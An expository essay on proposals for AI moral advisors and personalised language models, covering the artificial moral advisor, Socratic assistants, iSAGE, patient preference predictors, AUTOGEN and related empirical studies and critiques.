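Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, developed the idea into the artificial moral advisor, or AMA. They start from three ways in which people fall short of their own standards:

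- As information processors, people often lack the time or attention to gather the relevant facts. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin go.
- As judges, they let intuitions override the principles they consciously hold. Racial bias can distort the judgement of a committed egalitarian.
- As agents, they may judge correctly and still not act on it, because of weakness of will or a physical state such as low blood sugar.

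The AMA would work like an app that finds restaurants. Suppose a user cares about animal welfare and fair pay and wants dinner nearby.

1. The software takes in information about where the restaurants are, what they serve, where their meat comes from and what they pay their staff.
2. It models this information by the user's criteria. Wages now count, while the name of the restaurant and the colour of its sign, which can mislead diners, do not.
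3. It performs the task, in this case comparing each restaurant with the user's values.
4. It returns advice, which can be a ranked list. A vegetarian café that pays well might come first, then a place that serves free-range meat, with a burger bar that buys from factory farms at the bottom.

Few people could state a moral theory if the software asked for one, so it could instead ask them about particular cases and work out rules from their answers. Users might also choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts for people who want to be good Catholics but aren't sure what that requires. Couples could share their settings, so that the software could remind one partner that the other is vegetarian.

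An American app, the Humane Eating Project, already helped people find restaurants with vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food. Getting the data is harder, since few restaurants publish their dishwashers' wages.

### Firth's ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu compare the AMA to the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. On Firth's theory, to call an act right is to say that such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. The AMA has only some of the six characteristics Firth gave the observer.

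| Firth's condition | The AMA |
|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-ethical facts | Altered: it gathers only the facts that the user's criteria make relevant |
| Omnipercipient (able to imagine and use all the facts at once) | Altered: it processes the selected facts faster than a person could |
| Disinterested (favours no particular person or thing) | Met, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
| Dispassionate | Met, though it may advise users on which emotions are appropriate |
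| Consistent | Met: the same criteria and facts produce the same advice |
| Otherwise normal, like an average person | Dropped for the software, though a normal person uses it |

Firth's observer also gives everyone the same answer, while the AMA's advice is always conditional: if these are your principles, then you ought to go to that restaurant. One reason is that software can't gather every fact in the world, so it needs some test of which facts matter morally, and any such test assumes a view about morality. Giubilini and Savulescu let the user supply that view. They also think this respects the user's autonomy.

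The AMA's advice is conditional on the user's principles, so it can be correct even when those principles are terrible. The AMA therefore can't settle what "right" means, which was the main purpose of Firth's observer. Giubilini and Savulescu reject ethical relativism, and they hope the AMA will eventually move users towards more objective moral codes, as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". But the more it persuades, the less they can defend it by saying that it works from the user's own values.

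### Demanding advice

A consistent artificial moral advisor (AMA) will sometimes give advice that its user finds unreasonable. In Giubilini and Savulescu's example, the user wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way, which means doing as much good as possible and counting everyone equally. The AMA might recommend that this person give half of their income to charity.

They think such clashes are useful because the clashes can lead to reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together. The user might decide that giving a lot is a duty after all, or compromise on giving a third. Either way the user remains a utilitarian, and the result is a *narrow* reflective equilibrium. A *wide* one requires comparing whole moral outlooks. The user might then conclude that utilitarianism asks too much, and switch to a version that requires helping others only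 when it takes little sacrifice. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a recent design that uses several language models and is guided by this kind of adjustment.

But people also adjust their principles when they are making excuses, and the AMA can't distinguish a user who has a good reason to stop at a third from one who would rather buy a new car. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) predict that people will accept the advice that suits them and reject the rest. If the software learned from these reactions, it could end up only encouraging users to do what they already wanted. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, a later preregistered study, Liu and Moore found some support for this prediction. Whether an AI's moral verdict fitted people's existing beliefs affected how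 willing they were to act on it.

### Users with bad principles

A user could also ask the AMA to serve cruel or selfish principles. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that moral experts help program basic "moral filters" into the AMA so that it never advises, for example, killing or stealing. They admit that killing is sometimes justified, such as to stop someone who is about to blow up a building, but think these cases are rare enough to leave to people.

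Liu and colleagues reply that moral principles conflict every day. A filter against racial discrimination might stop a user from favouring minority-owned businesses, and a filter against violence might block advice to tackle an armed attacker. More carefully written rules could handle both cases, but somebody would have to decide what they should be, and the experts will disagree.

Filters don't help with users whose stated values are respectable. Klincewicz imagines John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John gives justice and benevolence the maximum weight, so the software advises him to report the officer. He doesn't, because he has convinced himself that Chinese people don't count in situations like this.

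Klincewicz would prefer software that argues with John, using reasons from Kantian or utilitarian ethics. He hopes it could take advantage of people's sometimes excessive trust in machines. This might work on John, but software that persuades people because they trust it too much could just as easily persuade them of something false.

### Emotion and motivation

Many philosophers and psychologists think that morality depends on emotion, which the AMA lacks. Giubilini and Savulescu respond that emotions serve as shortcuts when people can't work everything out, and draw attention to features of a situation that may matter. They argue that the AMA could do both with fewer mistakes. Disgust, for instance, may alert people to antisocial behaviour, but it also makes some people condemn homosexuality.

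They concede that the AMA cannot replace the feeling of approval that, on some theories, is what it means to accept a moral judgement. Emotions also link judgement to action, and to help with this they suggest adding sensors that warn users about their physical state. A user with low blood sugar, which one study linked to aggression in married couples, could then put off a difficult conversation.

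This matters because moral enhancement, as Persson and Savulescu define it, has to strengthen people's motivation. Telling someone which bin is for recycling doesn't strengthen any motive. By this definition, most of what the AMA offers is closer to cognitive enhancement, since it helps people process information and make judgments but does little to help them act. The sensors come closest to moral enhancement, but they only help users who already want to behave well.

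As long as people act better, the label seems unimportant for everyday choices, and perhaps for climate change, where some people would do more if they knew what helped. But the AMA can't replace moral bioenhancement in the argument about Ultimate Harm, because someone who plans to release a lethal virus doesn't have to ask it for moral advice. Giubilini and Savulescu say that people who object to altering human biology would need a new reason to object to software, but they don't say that the AMA is better than bioenhancement.

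### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, classify the proposals by how much they leave to the user. In "exhaustive" enhancement, machines make the moral decisions and people carry them out. In "auxiliary" enhancement, the user supplies the values, the machine works out what they imply, and the user accepts or rejects the result. Both of Savulescu's designs fall into this category. Lara and Deckers prefer "Socratic" enhancement, in which the machine questions the user's reasoning and gives no verdict.

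They reject the exhaustive approach partly because people disagree about which moral theory to program and because it would prevent moral progress. A machine that enforced the common values of the nineteenth century would have enforced that century's views about slavery and women. The auxiliary approach avoids this, but they think it leaves the user too passive. Users don't need to understand how the advice follows from their values, so if the software stopped working they might decide no better than before. The approach also gives them little reason to question those values. Savulescu and Maslen had acknowledged that their system might encourage deference more than deeper reflection.

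With a Socratic assistant, the user proposes an answer first. The assistant then checks the facts, asks what unclear words mean and points out fallacies. It explains what the main ethical theories imply and warns the user if tiredness or noise might be affecting their judgement. Once the user has decided, it can suggest how to carry out the decision. It might do better than the AMA with John, because it would ask him why he thinks justice doesn't apply to Chinese people.

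In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) calls the assistant SocrAI and adds training in imagining how other people think and feel. Some of his criteria for good reasoning match ones Savulescu had proposed with G. Owen Schaefer, so Lara's position is closer to Savulescu's than Lara's criticism of the AMA suggests.

SocrAI is probably not as neutral about values as Lara wants it to be. He and Deckers want it to press users for an ultimate criterion that makes all their moral judgments coherent, but many careful philosophers believe that there are several basic duties and no such criterion. Lara also admits that the process will appeal only to people who share, to some extent, Socrates's view that an unexamined life is not worth living. Someone who just wants to know which eggs to buy probably doesn't want to be questioned about their moral views.

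### Deference and moral skill

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, also favour the Socratic design, and they explain in more detail what is wrong with simply taking advice. If a friend tells you that it is raining and you believe him, you defer to him, whereas if he points at the window and you look, he has inspired you to find out for yourself.

Deference is a good way to learn most facts, but Landes and colleagues argue that in ethics it doesn't give people understanding. Someone who has learned only on authority that it is wrong to steal from a friend may not know what to do in an unfamiliar case. People who defer also get less practice, and their moral skills may fade, much as relying on satellite navigation can weaken a person's sense of direction. Landes and colleagues expect AMA users to be especially deferential, because people tend to think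 their own values are better than other people's and so will readily trust a machine that starts from their own.

This objection is stronger for some kinds of advice than for others. Looking up which eggs are free-range doesn't weaken anyone's moral skills, because knowing about egg farming isn't one. The risk is greater if the software weighs a promise to a friend against a stranger's needs. People can also learn from AI. Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players improved after seeing how AI programs play. Giubilini and Savulescu could meet much of the objection by having the AMA explain its reasons, but this would only help if users considered them.

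### How people respond to moral advice from AI

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies that bear on this question. In the first, participants considered everyday moral dilemmas and rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much. In the second, participants interacted with a real language model, and neither its past performance nor its perceived trustworthiness affected how persuasive it was. In the third, the model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. There is therefore little evidence that good arguments persuade people here, although people seem to notice when the reasons are nonsense.

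An experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Participants read advice, with or without an argument, and then judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced them in both cases. However, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that advice with reasoning changed moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people did, and that unexplained advice had less effect. The evidence on whether giving reasons makes advice more influential is therefore mixed. These experiments measured how advice changed people's answers, and a much longer study would be needed to find out whether their own judgement got worse.

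Many people are reluctant to take moral advice from AI. In four preregistered studies with more than 2,600 participants, described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted artificial moral advisors less than human ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. This distrust might make it harder for the AMA to persuade anyone to give away half of their income, although a committed utilitarian may react differently.

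The reluctance seems to weaken when people see the advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared answers from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist on dilemmas from the column. The 187 participants included laypeople, business students and a panel of scholars and clergy. The participants rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. In a second experiment with 642 people, about 73% wanted a human adviser before reading any advice. That fell to 53% after they read it, and to 46% when the researchers hid who had written it.

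### Collective reflective equilibrium

The AMA and its rivals mostly advise one person at a time. *AI Moral Enhancement* objects that such proposals overlook how people already improve morally, which is by discussing moral questions with each other. In 2021 Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a method that takes other people's views into account, but it is for making public policy. Their "collective reflective equilibrium in practice" uses data on public attitudes to help decide policy on controversial new technologies.

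Their test case was driverless cars. In the Moral Machine, an online survey run from MIT, more than two million people had chosen whom a car should save when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Respondents generally preferred to save more people over fewer and the young over the old, and tended to favour people of higher social status.

Savulescu and his co-authors think that governments should treat such results as one input into deliberation, rather than turn them directly into rules or ignore them. The aim is to find a policy that fits public attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. Attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree about the ethics, and for less where there is an ethical consensus.

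Several moral theories support saving more lives, so a government could act on that preference with some confidence. It should disregard a preference for saving an executive over a homeless person, however popular it is. Age is harder because there are serious arguments on both sides, so public opinion might reasonably decide the policy. The method gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides which disagreements are reasonable, so two committees could draw different policies from the same survey. It could also lead to different rules in different countries, since the preference for saving the young was weaker in much of East Asia.

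## Language models trained on one person: advice, medical choices and credit

The artificial moral advisor (AMA) of 2018 needed users to state their values or answer questions about particular cases. From 2023, Savulescu and co-authors, usually including Brian Earp and Sebastian Porsdam Mann, proposed software that would learn from what people had already written and done. They applied the idea to moral advice, to medical decisions for patients who can't speak for themselves, and to academic writing.

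### How a model learns from one person

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of books and web pages, which sets billions of internal numbers. To *fine-tune* the model, they continue the training on a much smaller collection, such as one person's emails, blog posts and medical records. This shifts the numbers, making the model more likely to continue a sentence as that person would.

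Given the opening "If I could no longer recognise my children, I would want", a general model will continue with something many people might write, while a model fine-tuned on the emails of a woman who often wrote about dreading dementia should continue with something closer to her view. Developers can give some records more weight by repeating them during training. They can also skip fine-tuning and put the records in the prompt, the text the model receives as input.

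Fine-tuning easily captures a person's style, but capturing their opinions is harder. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked people to pick Dennett's real answer to a question from a set of five, in which the model had written the other four. Experts on Dennett's work chose correctly about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The imitation was impressive, but Dennett left decades of systematic argument to train on, while most people leave less systematic writing, such as text messages.

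### iSAGE

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) applied the method to moral advice. Savulescu was a co-author, and part of the paper criticises his own earlier designs. They say that existing advisors treat a person's morality as static. Users of the AMA can update their values, but the software doesn't follow how those values develop. This is a little unfair to Savulescu and Maslen's 2015 design, which adjusted the user's weights to match behaviour. Giubilini and colleagues also find the Socratic assistant too narrow, because its emphasis on logical rigour may leave too little room for emotion.

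Giubilini and colleagues think values change partly because choices shape them. An environmentalist whose family lives a long flight away may not know whether the climate or her family matters more to her until she decides whether to go. If so, introspection won't always reveal her values, because there may be no settled ranking to find. She can also learn about herself by inference from her past choices and feelings, much as a close friend would. Friends often notice habits that we miss, and we tend to remember ourselves too favorably. The argument only needs inference to be one good way to gain self-knowledge, which seems hard to deny, and they don't reject introspection.

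Their proposed system is called iSAGE, short for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics". The user would choose the training data, which might include:

- written reflections on ethical topics and answers to ethics questionnaires
- social media activity and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas
- records of behaviour, such as the links the user clicks on
- continuing feeds from a calendar, email, bank account or fitness tracker

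If a user asked for advice, iSAGE would describe the kind of person who makes the choices the user has made, the values such a person puts first, and what they would therefore probably do now. It would also give its reasons and its level of confidence, so that the user could disagree.

Giubilini and colleagues give the example of Alex, who cares about family and loyalty and calls her parents every week. She takes a job with long hours and a lot of travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that the gaps between visits are growing, and suggests scheduling video calls before her next trips. It also points out that over the past year she seems to have been giving more weight to career and success relative to family and loyalty, and leaves her to decide whether she wants this change.

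This is better than adjusting her weights without telling her, as the 2015 design would have done. But a calendar records what people did under the constraints they faced. The gaps between Alex's visits to her parents would look the same whether she cares less about them than she used to or has a demanding boss and a mortgage. Predicting what someone would do also doesn't give him a reason to do it. A man who has always been selfish isn't justified in keeping the money because a person like him probably would. The proposal partly allows for this, since iSAGE could also consult a model of somebody the user admires, such as Peter Singer.

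iSAGE was a hypothetical design. Giubilini and colleagues say that nobody had yet tested language models' ability to infer preferences in the context of personal moral guidance. They also worry that an environmentalist who learns how far she falls short might give up on the cause, and that a forecast of someone's character might help to bring itself about.

### The Anchoring Problem

If people's values change, an advisor has to decide which version of the person to serve. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that holds users to the values they started with ("dropping anchor") may ignore real changes of mind, while one that accepts whatever users now say they value ("chasing the horizon") may help them make excuses.

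Lang imagines an advisor with two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to be. It gives whatever advice should bring the first closer to the second. A lapsed vegetarian is staying with a generous host who offers a meat dish, and asks what to do. The advisor reminds the user of their wish to be vegetarian, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. Lang sees three possible explanations:

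1. The advisor's models were wrong, and the user never held this ideal.
2. The models were right, but the user's values have changed.
3. The models are still right, and the user is denying an ideal they still hold, through weakness of will or lack of self-knowledge.

An honest user with some insight can distinguish the first two by saying "I never believed that" or "I no longer believe that". The third is harder to identify, because a person affected by it says exactly the same things. Lang's hard case is the AMA's utilitarian user, who gives up strict utilitarianism after it advises a very large donation.

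Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor asks what the user used to believe, what they felt on hearing the advice, and whether they have ever met a standard that once seemed too demanding. A sudden, convenient change of values needs more explanation than a small one with an obvious cause. If the discussion settles nothing, the advisor leaves its models as they are and waits. Lang suggests treating a sense of having betrayed oneself as evidence of weakness, but admits that it can mislead. For example, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape slavery, even though he is right to help him.

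The proposal handles the problem about as well as a good friend would, which is probably the most anyone can ask. But it moves far from the original appeal of personalisation, which was that the software would know users from their records. In the cases that matter most, the records can't settle the question, so the advisor has to question the user, much as a Socratic assistant does. Either of them, if fluent, can also persuade the other to change their view. Lang acknowledges the danger of advisors persuading users in this way and recommends that advisors use restrained methods of influence by default.

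### Predicting what a patient would want

Patients who have lost the capacity to decide can't take part in co-reasoning. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Under the usual standard in such cases, "substituted judgment", relatives are meant to choose as the patient would have chosen.

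Annette Rid and David Wendler had already proposed a predictor that uses surveys. It would find out what people of S's age, sex and background say they would want, and assume that she is similar. Critics objected that this treats her as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid, Wendler and Savulescu, responded with the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on the individual patient. If S had unusual views, a P4 might pick them up where a survey would miss them. Its training material could include:

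- emails, posts, health records and transcribed conversations with doctors
- answers that the patient gave, while well, to questions about possible treatments
- choices between trade-offs in a specially designed test or game
- what relatives say about the patient's preferences

It would also try to predict how strongly the patient held these preferences, and how much she would want her family to be involved.

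The argument for building a P4 depends heavily on how badly relatives predict what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, which covered 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Each study asked patients what they would want in hypothetical scenarios and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues describe relatives' accuracy as hovering around chance, which understates it, but an error rate of almost a third is still alarming for life-or-death decisions.

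### Have the predictors been accurate?

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the group was working on its own prototype but had not finished or formally tested it. The paper relies on two related studies.

The first is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others. (Starke and Jox had earlier criticised the P4.) They used data on 1,811 Swiss survey participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on more detailed information about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

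This is good evidence that software can match relatives on one question, but weaker evidence for the P4, because none of the three models learned from a person's emails or other writing. The demographic model also beat the partners, so the models may have done well largely because partners answer this question poorly.

In the second study, researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. Earp and colleagues report that the model reached about 85% on a standard social survey, and say that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than most relatives achieve. The 85% is the rate at which the model matched people's answers, about 69%, divided by the rate at which people matched their own answers from two weeks before, about 81%. It is unfair to expect software to predict people better than they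 predict themselves, but the comparison with relatives' 68% should use the 69%. Even then, the tasks differ, since many survey questions had more than two possible answers.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the Stanford model had the whole interview in its prompt. She expects a fine-tuned P4 to do worse because it would lack direct access to the patient's words.

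*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict how individuals would allocate donated kidneys, with less encouraging results. Showing the models 20 of a person's decisions barely improved their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted that person's choices with 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in a version that allowed indecision. The language models received the examples in their prompts, so fine-tuning might have worked better. Still, the result suggests that a simpler program may be the better tool if patients are willing to answer structured questions in advance. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped propose the P4, is working on an approach that asks patients to make choices in sample scenarios.

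### Objections to the P4

Marchegiani's main objection is a dilemma. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should read it themselves, because fine-tuning removes who she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. If the records contain no such evidence, the P4 will still produce an answer in her voice, filling the gaps with what the general model learned from other people. The family may be unable to tell whether an answer is based on her records or on that other material. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources.

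The dilemma leaves out an important case, in which the records contain hundreds of small hints but no clear statement. A model might combine these hints better than a tired relative could. But Earp and colleagues' own example supports Marchegiani. They imagine a P4 explaining that in June 1990 John emailed Jack about Jack's father, who could not communicate after a stroke, and wrote that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. The email is the useful evidence, and a search tool would find it without any risk of inventing it. Until someone shows that a P4 can combine weak evidence accurately, a search tool seems safer to give a family.

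Others deny that accuracy is enough. Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't ask this of relatives. If Grandpa once said he would refuse treatment in a coma with poor odds of recovery, his family can respect his wishes without knowing why he held them. That is right when the patient has told his family what he wants, as Grandpa did, but a P4 would often have to guess at something the patient never said. The reasons then matter more, because they would show whether the guess fits her.

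Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that the P4 should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would actually choose a different one. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that she would, on reflection, want. This is sensible, but it raises the Anchoring Problem for a patient who can no longer say which of her preferences she stands by. It also makes the P4 harder to test, because the studies above score predictions against what people say they would choose. A prediction that correctly discounted someone's fear of needles would be scored as an error.

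Families may also find it hard to disagree with a machine that seems to speak for the patient. Earp and colleagues want its use to be optional and people to make the final decision. They note that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after being told how often relatives don't know a patient's preferences. For a small study of planning ahead, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in four workshops train a prototype to act as their proxy. They found related worries and concluded that designers need to manage users' expectations and settle who oversees such an agent and when it should stop acting.

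### AUTOGEN

The group did build personalised models for a less dangerous purpose, academic writing. In 2023 Porsdam Mann, Earp, Savulescu and two colleagues described AUTOGEN, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on academic papers. They trained one model on each of these three authors' published work and a fourth on all three combined, then had the models draft sections of real and hypothetical papers. The results varied more in quality than those of ordinary GPT-3, but many were better in style, format and new ideas. The 2024 P4 paper cites the exercise as a proof of principle that a model can adapt to a person's style and arguments, though this is quite different from predicting whether the person would want a feeding tube.

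Alexandre Erler replied with *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish?*, a commentary on the pitfalls of pursuing academic enhancement this way. As the title suggests, academics already feel pressure to publish, and a tool that speeds up writing could leave them writing more papers just to keep up. The tool would also help established scholars most, since doctoral students have little writing to train it on.

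Sebastian Laacke and Charlotte Gauckler made a more basic criticism in *Why Personalized Large Language Models Fail to Do What Ethics is All About*. A paper in ethics has to justify its conclusion, and a model can imitate the style of Savulescu's arguments without producing a sound one. This was a strong objection to GPT-3, and newer models reason far better. But fine-tuning a model on a philosopher's old papers also pulls it towards what he has already said, which is a problem if he needs to notice where he was wrong.

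### Credit and blame

Writing with such a tool also raises the question of who deserves credit for the result. In another 2023 paper, Porsdam Mann, Earp, Savulescu and colleagues argued that generative AI creates a credit–blame asymmetry. People who use it earn less credit for good output than if they had done the work themselves, but they are still to blame for bad output. This is because credit usually depends on skill or effort, and typing a short request takes little of either, while blame can rest on carelessness alone. For example, a doctor who asks a chatbot to write a patient leaflet deserves little credit if the leaflet is clear, but is to blame if it gives a dangerous dose and the doctor hands it out unread.

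Personalisation might restore some of the credit, since an AUTOGEN user did the work that trained the model. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and colleagues tested how people assign credit and blame in a preregistered experiment, published in 2024, with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged a person who had produced something beneficial or harmful with an ordinary language model, with a personalised one, or with no AI. They generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than to users of the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants also blamed people more for harmful output produced with either kind of model than for harmful output produced without AI.

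Personalisation therefore seems to narrow the asymmetry between credit and blame only by increasing credit. The experiment measured public opinion, and the public may be too generous with credit. An author whose old papers trained the model has already received credit for those papers, and co-authors who wrote parts of them may have a claim to some of the credit.

### What an AI friend owes

Credit and blame concern the user. A wider question is how people and AI systems should treat each other when the AI takes on a human role, such as adviser, tutor or friend. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, a paper with several dozen co-authors including Savulescu, start from the fact that people judge the same act differently in different relationships. A parent who won't feed a hungry child does something terrible, while a restaurant owner who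 won't feed a customer without money may not. They distinguish four functions that a relationship can serve:

| Function | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Care | Helping according to need, without expecting repayment |
| Transaction | Exchanging benefits of comparable value |
| Hierarchy | Leading and following where one person has authority |
| Mating | Finding and keeping sexual partners |

Friendship between people is based mostly on care, and friends avoid keeping track of what they owe each other. An AI friend can offer something similar, since it is patient at any hour and asks for nothing back. But Earp and colleagues assume that present systems feel nothing, so the AI has no suffering for the user to relieve, and if it displays sadness, the user doesn't owe it the comfort that a sad human friend would deserve. Anyone who thinks that AI systems might be conscious will reject this step.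 The AI also helps because a company has set it up to do so, which the company can change, and not out of concern for the user.

They compare this to parents paying a nanny to care for their child, where a commercial relationship lies behind a caring one. If the parents can no longer afford the nanny, they will try to prepare the child for the loss, and the nanny may well want to help. A company that withdraws an AI friend has no such built-in concern for the user. When an update to the companion app Replika stopped its characters from responding to sexual advances, some users were distressed, and some said the change had also harmed their companion. On Earp and colleagues' account, users can be justified in complaining about their own distress, but not about harm to the companion. The distress is real, and the company that caused it should answer for it, since the AI can't.

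The framework covers kinds of relationship, and Earp and colleagues leave open which norms should govern AI systems that imitate a particular person. iSAGE would be hard to classify because no human friend or adviser is a copy of the person asking for advice. A family might find a P4 even harder to classify, since it would answer questions as if it were the patient, who could be in the next room.
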